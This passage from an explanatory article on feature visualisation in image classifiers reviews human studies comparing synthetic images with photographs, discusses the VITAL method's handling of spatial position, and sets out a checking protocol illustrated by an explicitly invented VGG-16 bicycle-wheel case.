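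Unfamiliar content alone does not explain the visualisations' low scores. Geirhos and colleagues repeated the comparison among photographs with NINCO, a collection of objects that belong to none of the ImageNet classes. Except in the last few layers, NINCO photographs of the same class were still much more similar to each other than visualisations were to photographs. The visualisations may still score low because they are further from ordinary photographs than NINCO is.

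Accentuated images scored much better on path similarity, as described earlier, which counts in their favour. But an image can score well on this measure and still contain an object, such as a cow, that has no effect on the unit's activation.

Geirhos and colleagues also consider a user who knows only which images give a unit its highest and lowest responses, and what those responses are. They prove that no method of predicting the unit's response to other images can guarantee a smaller error than always guessing the midpoint between those two responses, even if the user also knows that the unit belongs to a neural network.

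Two units can share the same best image and the same maximum but respond differently to other images. For example, suppose one unit computes max(0, w·x) and another computes 5.45 · max(0, w·x − 2), where w is again (1, 2, −1) and images have a norm of at most 1. Both reach their maximum of 2.45 on the same image, but when w·x is 1.9, the first outputs 1.9 and the second outputs 0.

The proof covers the worst case, and how often training produces such misleading units is unknown. A preliminary result suggests that some units are easier to interpret than others. For 84 units in InceptionV1, Geirhos and colleagues started searches from the 20 photographs that activated each unit most. People in an earlier experiment had tended to find a unit easier to interpret if its gradient changed direction less in the first steps of these searches (rank correlation −0.36, p = .001). However, the distance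 between the search path and a straight line showed no such relationship.

### What people learn from synthetic images

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) tested how useful visualisations are to people in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*. Participants first saw examples that excited a channel in InceptionV1 very strongly or very weakly. The examples were either real photographs or synthetic images made with the recipe from *Feature Visualization*. Participants then chose which of two photographs would strongly excite the channel.

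| Examples shown | Correct with synthetic images | Correct with photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Nine strong and nine weak, 10 participants | 82% | 92% |
| Nine strong and nine weak, second experiment | 72% | 91% |
| One strong, second experiment | 64% | 73% |

Guessing would be right 50% of the time, so the synthetic images did help, but photographs helped more in every comparison. In the first experiment, participants also answered about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs. The advantage held for experts and laypeople, and for channels the researchers had picked because they looked easy to interpret. The condition with one strong example is closest to an overlay, where the user typically has a single synthetic picture.

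*How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) reports the test that comes closest to the local claim. The researchers made two versions of the same photograph, each with a 90-by-90-pixel square covered in a different place. The 323 online participants, in five groups, had to choose the version that excited the channel more, which meant judging which part of the photograph mattered.

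Participants without any examples were right 60% of the time, and those with synthetic images 67%. Results were about the same as with synthetic images alone when participants saw photographs, photographs mixed with synthetic images, or photographs blurred everywhere except the most important patch. Seeing where the important patch lay in other photographs therefore gave no clear advantage. Always choosing the version that left the main object visible would have been right 63% of the time.

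This result is a problem for the argument that optimisation separates causes from mere correlates. If people could use that separation, the synthetic images should have been clearly better than photographs at showing which patch mattered.

Critics could object that photographs have an unfair advantage as examples because the questions also use photographs. Borowski and colleagues reply that users mainly want to explain how a network behaves on natural images. This reply works well for both claims here, which concern photographs, but less well for someone studying how a network responds to unusual inputs.

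More importantly, both studies used channel targets and synthetic images that had no spatial relationship to the photographs in the questions, so they provide little evidence about whether an aligned visualisation would help. The small test of accentuated images described earlier came closer to addressing this, but the advantage of those images over photographs is uncertain.

### Newer methods and their position problem

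The human studies tested a method from 2017, and newer methods may do better. *VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) searches for an image whose activations have the same distribution as those of selected photographs, instead of maximising a response. For each channel, it sorts the activations of the synthetic image and of the photographs by size, then reduces the squared differences between the two lists.

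For hidden units, they first weight each activation by its relevance to the target, because an active feature may not affect the target. In their example, the unit detects animal ears. One channel in an earlier block is active for the ears and another for the background, but only the ear channel is relevant to the unit.

Görgün and colleagues report that their images did better in a user study and on other measures than images from three other synthesis methods, including MACO. Their method also discourages repetition, because extra copies of a pattern produce too many high activations, but it does little to control where the pattern appears. The response maps 6, 0, 0, −1 and 0, −1, 6, 0 are identical once sorted, so the method treats them as a perfect match although the pattern has moved. The researchers acknowledge that all the methods they tested, including their own, have difficulty with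 complex spatial arrangements.

Comparing synthetic images with photographs can also support a general claim. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues found that images optimised from noise for concepts such as "boat" and "pool table" showed patterns consistent with those in the photographs that best matched each concept. They judged this by eye, so the comparison supports their reading of the patterns but is not evidence about position.

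### A checking protocol

The checks below apply to one unit and one photograph. The user should keep the original search's settings and repeat each search with fresh noise.

| Check | Result that supports the visualisation | What a failure means |
|---|---|---|
| Shift the photograph by a few pixels and keep the same unit | The pattern moves with it | If the pattern stays, the unit or the image border fixes its position. If it scatters, the seed does not fix it |
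| Start from an unrelated photograph | The same kind of pattern appears | The content came from the original photograph, or the unit has several preferred patterns |
| Randomise the weights | v changes completely | v mostly reflects the photograph and the architecture |
| Compare the response with searches from noise | The responses are similar | The seed, the penalty or a short run held the search at a weaker image |
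| Compare the response with that to the best photographs | It is not far above them | The picture lies outside the unit's normal range |
| Plot the response as the pattern moves | There is a clear peak at its position | If the curve is flat, the unit barely distinguishes those positions |
| Insert the pattern into neutral images | The response rises | The effect depends on the rest of the photograph |
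| Cover the object in the original photograph | The response falls | Something else caused most of the response |

If the pattern follows the photograph in a shift check, the overlay is working as intended, but the pattern's position then comes from the photograph and doesn't show which position the unit prefers. Only the curve of the unit's response against displacement shows that preference.

Shifting the input by exactly one stride and moving to the neighbouring unit tests the software. If both receptive fields lie inside the image and the noise shifts too, plain gradient ascent must give the same v, moved by one stride. Any other result points to an error in the program.

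The insertion check is best run as two separate tests. Inserting the synthetic pattern v tests the general claim, while inserting the object cut out of the original photograph also helps test the local claim. Fading the edges of the insert prevents a hard outline from exciting the unit.

A plain grey image can still activate parts of a network, so choosing a neutral background takes some care. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) describes using feature visualisation to search for an image that makes all the inputs to the last layer zero. The class scores then depend only on that layer's biases, so the image gives the classifier no information. For a hidden unit, a user could search for an image that makes the unit's inputs zero, and use it alongside several plain backgrounds.

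### An invented case

The following case and its numbers are invented. A user of VGG-16 has a photograph of a bicycle in front of a wall and chooses a unit just before the fifth pooling layer. The unit's receptive field lies entirely within the image and covers the front wheel. In the visualisation, bright spokes and a rim appear exactly where the wheel is in the photograph.

| Measurement | Result |
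|---|---|
| Response to the unaltered photograph | 18 |
| Highest response to any photograph in a large collection | 30 |
| 20 searches from the photograph with noise | Responses of 76 to 84, spokes within 2 pixels of the wheel's centre |
| 20 searches from noise | Responses of 86 to 95, spokes up to 7 pixels from the centre of the field, no rim |
| 20 searches after shifting the photograph by 8 pixels | Spokes shift by 7 to 9 pixels in 19 runs |
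| 20 searches from a photograph of a beach, with an initial response of 1 | Spokes in every run, no rim |
| 20 searches with random weights | Average correlation with the original v of 0.05 |
| Finished pattern moved across the image | Over 90% of the response up to 6 pixels away, 55% at 12 pixels |
| Wheel covered in the photograph | Response falls from 18 to 6 |
| Equally large area covered elsewhere in the field | Response falls from 18 to 17 |
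| 50 neutral images | Average response of 1 |
| Synthetic spokes inserted into the neutral images | Average response of 41 |
| Wheel from the photograph inserted into the neutral images | 11 with the whole wheel, 10 with only the spokes, 2 with only the rim |

The spokes also appear when the search starts from noise or from the beach image, so they did not come from the bicycle photograph. They disappear when the network's weights are random, and they raise the unit's response when placed on neutral backgrounds. Together, these are good evidence that spokes excite the unit. The rim appears only when the search starts from the bicycle photograph, and it hardly raises the response on its own, so it is mostly left over from the photograph.

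The beach searches produced equally clear spokes in a photograph without a wheel, so the original overlay could not have established the local claim. Covering the wheel does support that claim, because it removed two thirds of the response, while covering another area made little difference. The cut-out wheel also raised the response to neutral images by 10. The response of 6 that was left after the user covered the wheel remains unexplained.

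The overlay followed the photograph in 19 of 20 runs, but the true share of exceptions could be as high as 22% at the 95% confidence level. The pattern's position within the wheel shows little about the unit, because moving the pattern by up to 6 pixels changes the response by less than 10%.

The finished images excite the unit more than twice as strongly as any photograph in the collection. The user therefore looks at the 100 photographs that excite the unit most. In 71 of them, lines radiate from a point, as in wheels, umbrellas and palm leaves. The other 29 show parallel stripes, which never appeared in the visualisations.

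The user can report that radiating lines strongly excite this unit, and that the wheel accounts for about two thirds of its response to the bicycle photograph. The report should give the tolerance of about 6 pixels and state that the starting photograph determined where the spokes appeared. Calling the unit a wheel detector would overstate the result, because the rim has little effect on it and stripes also excite it.
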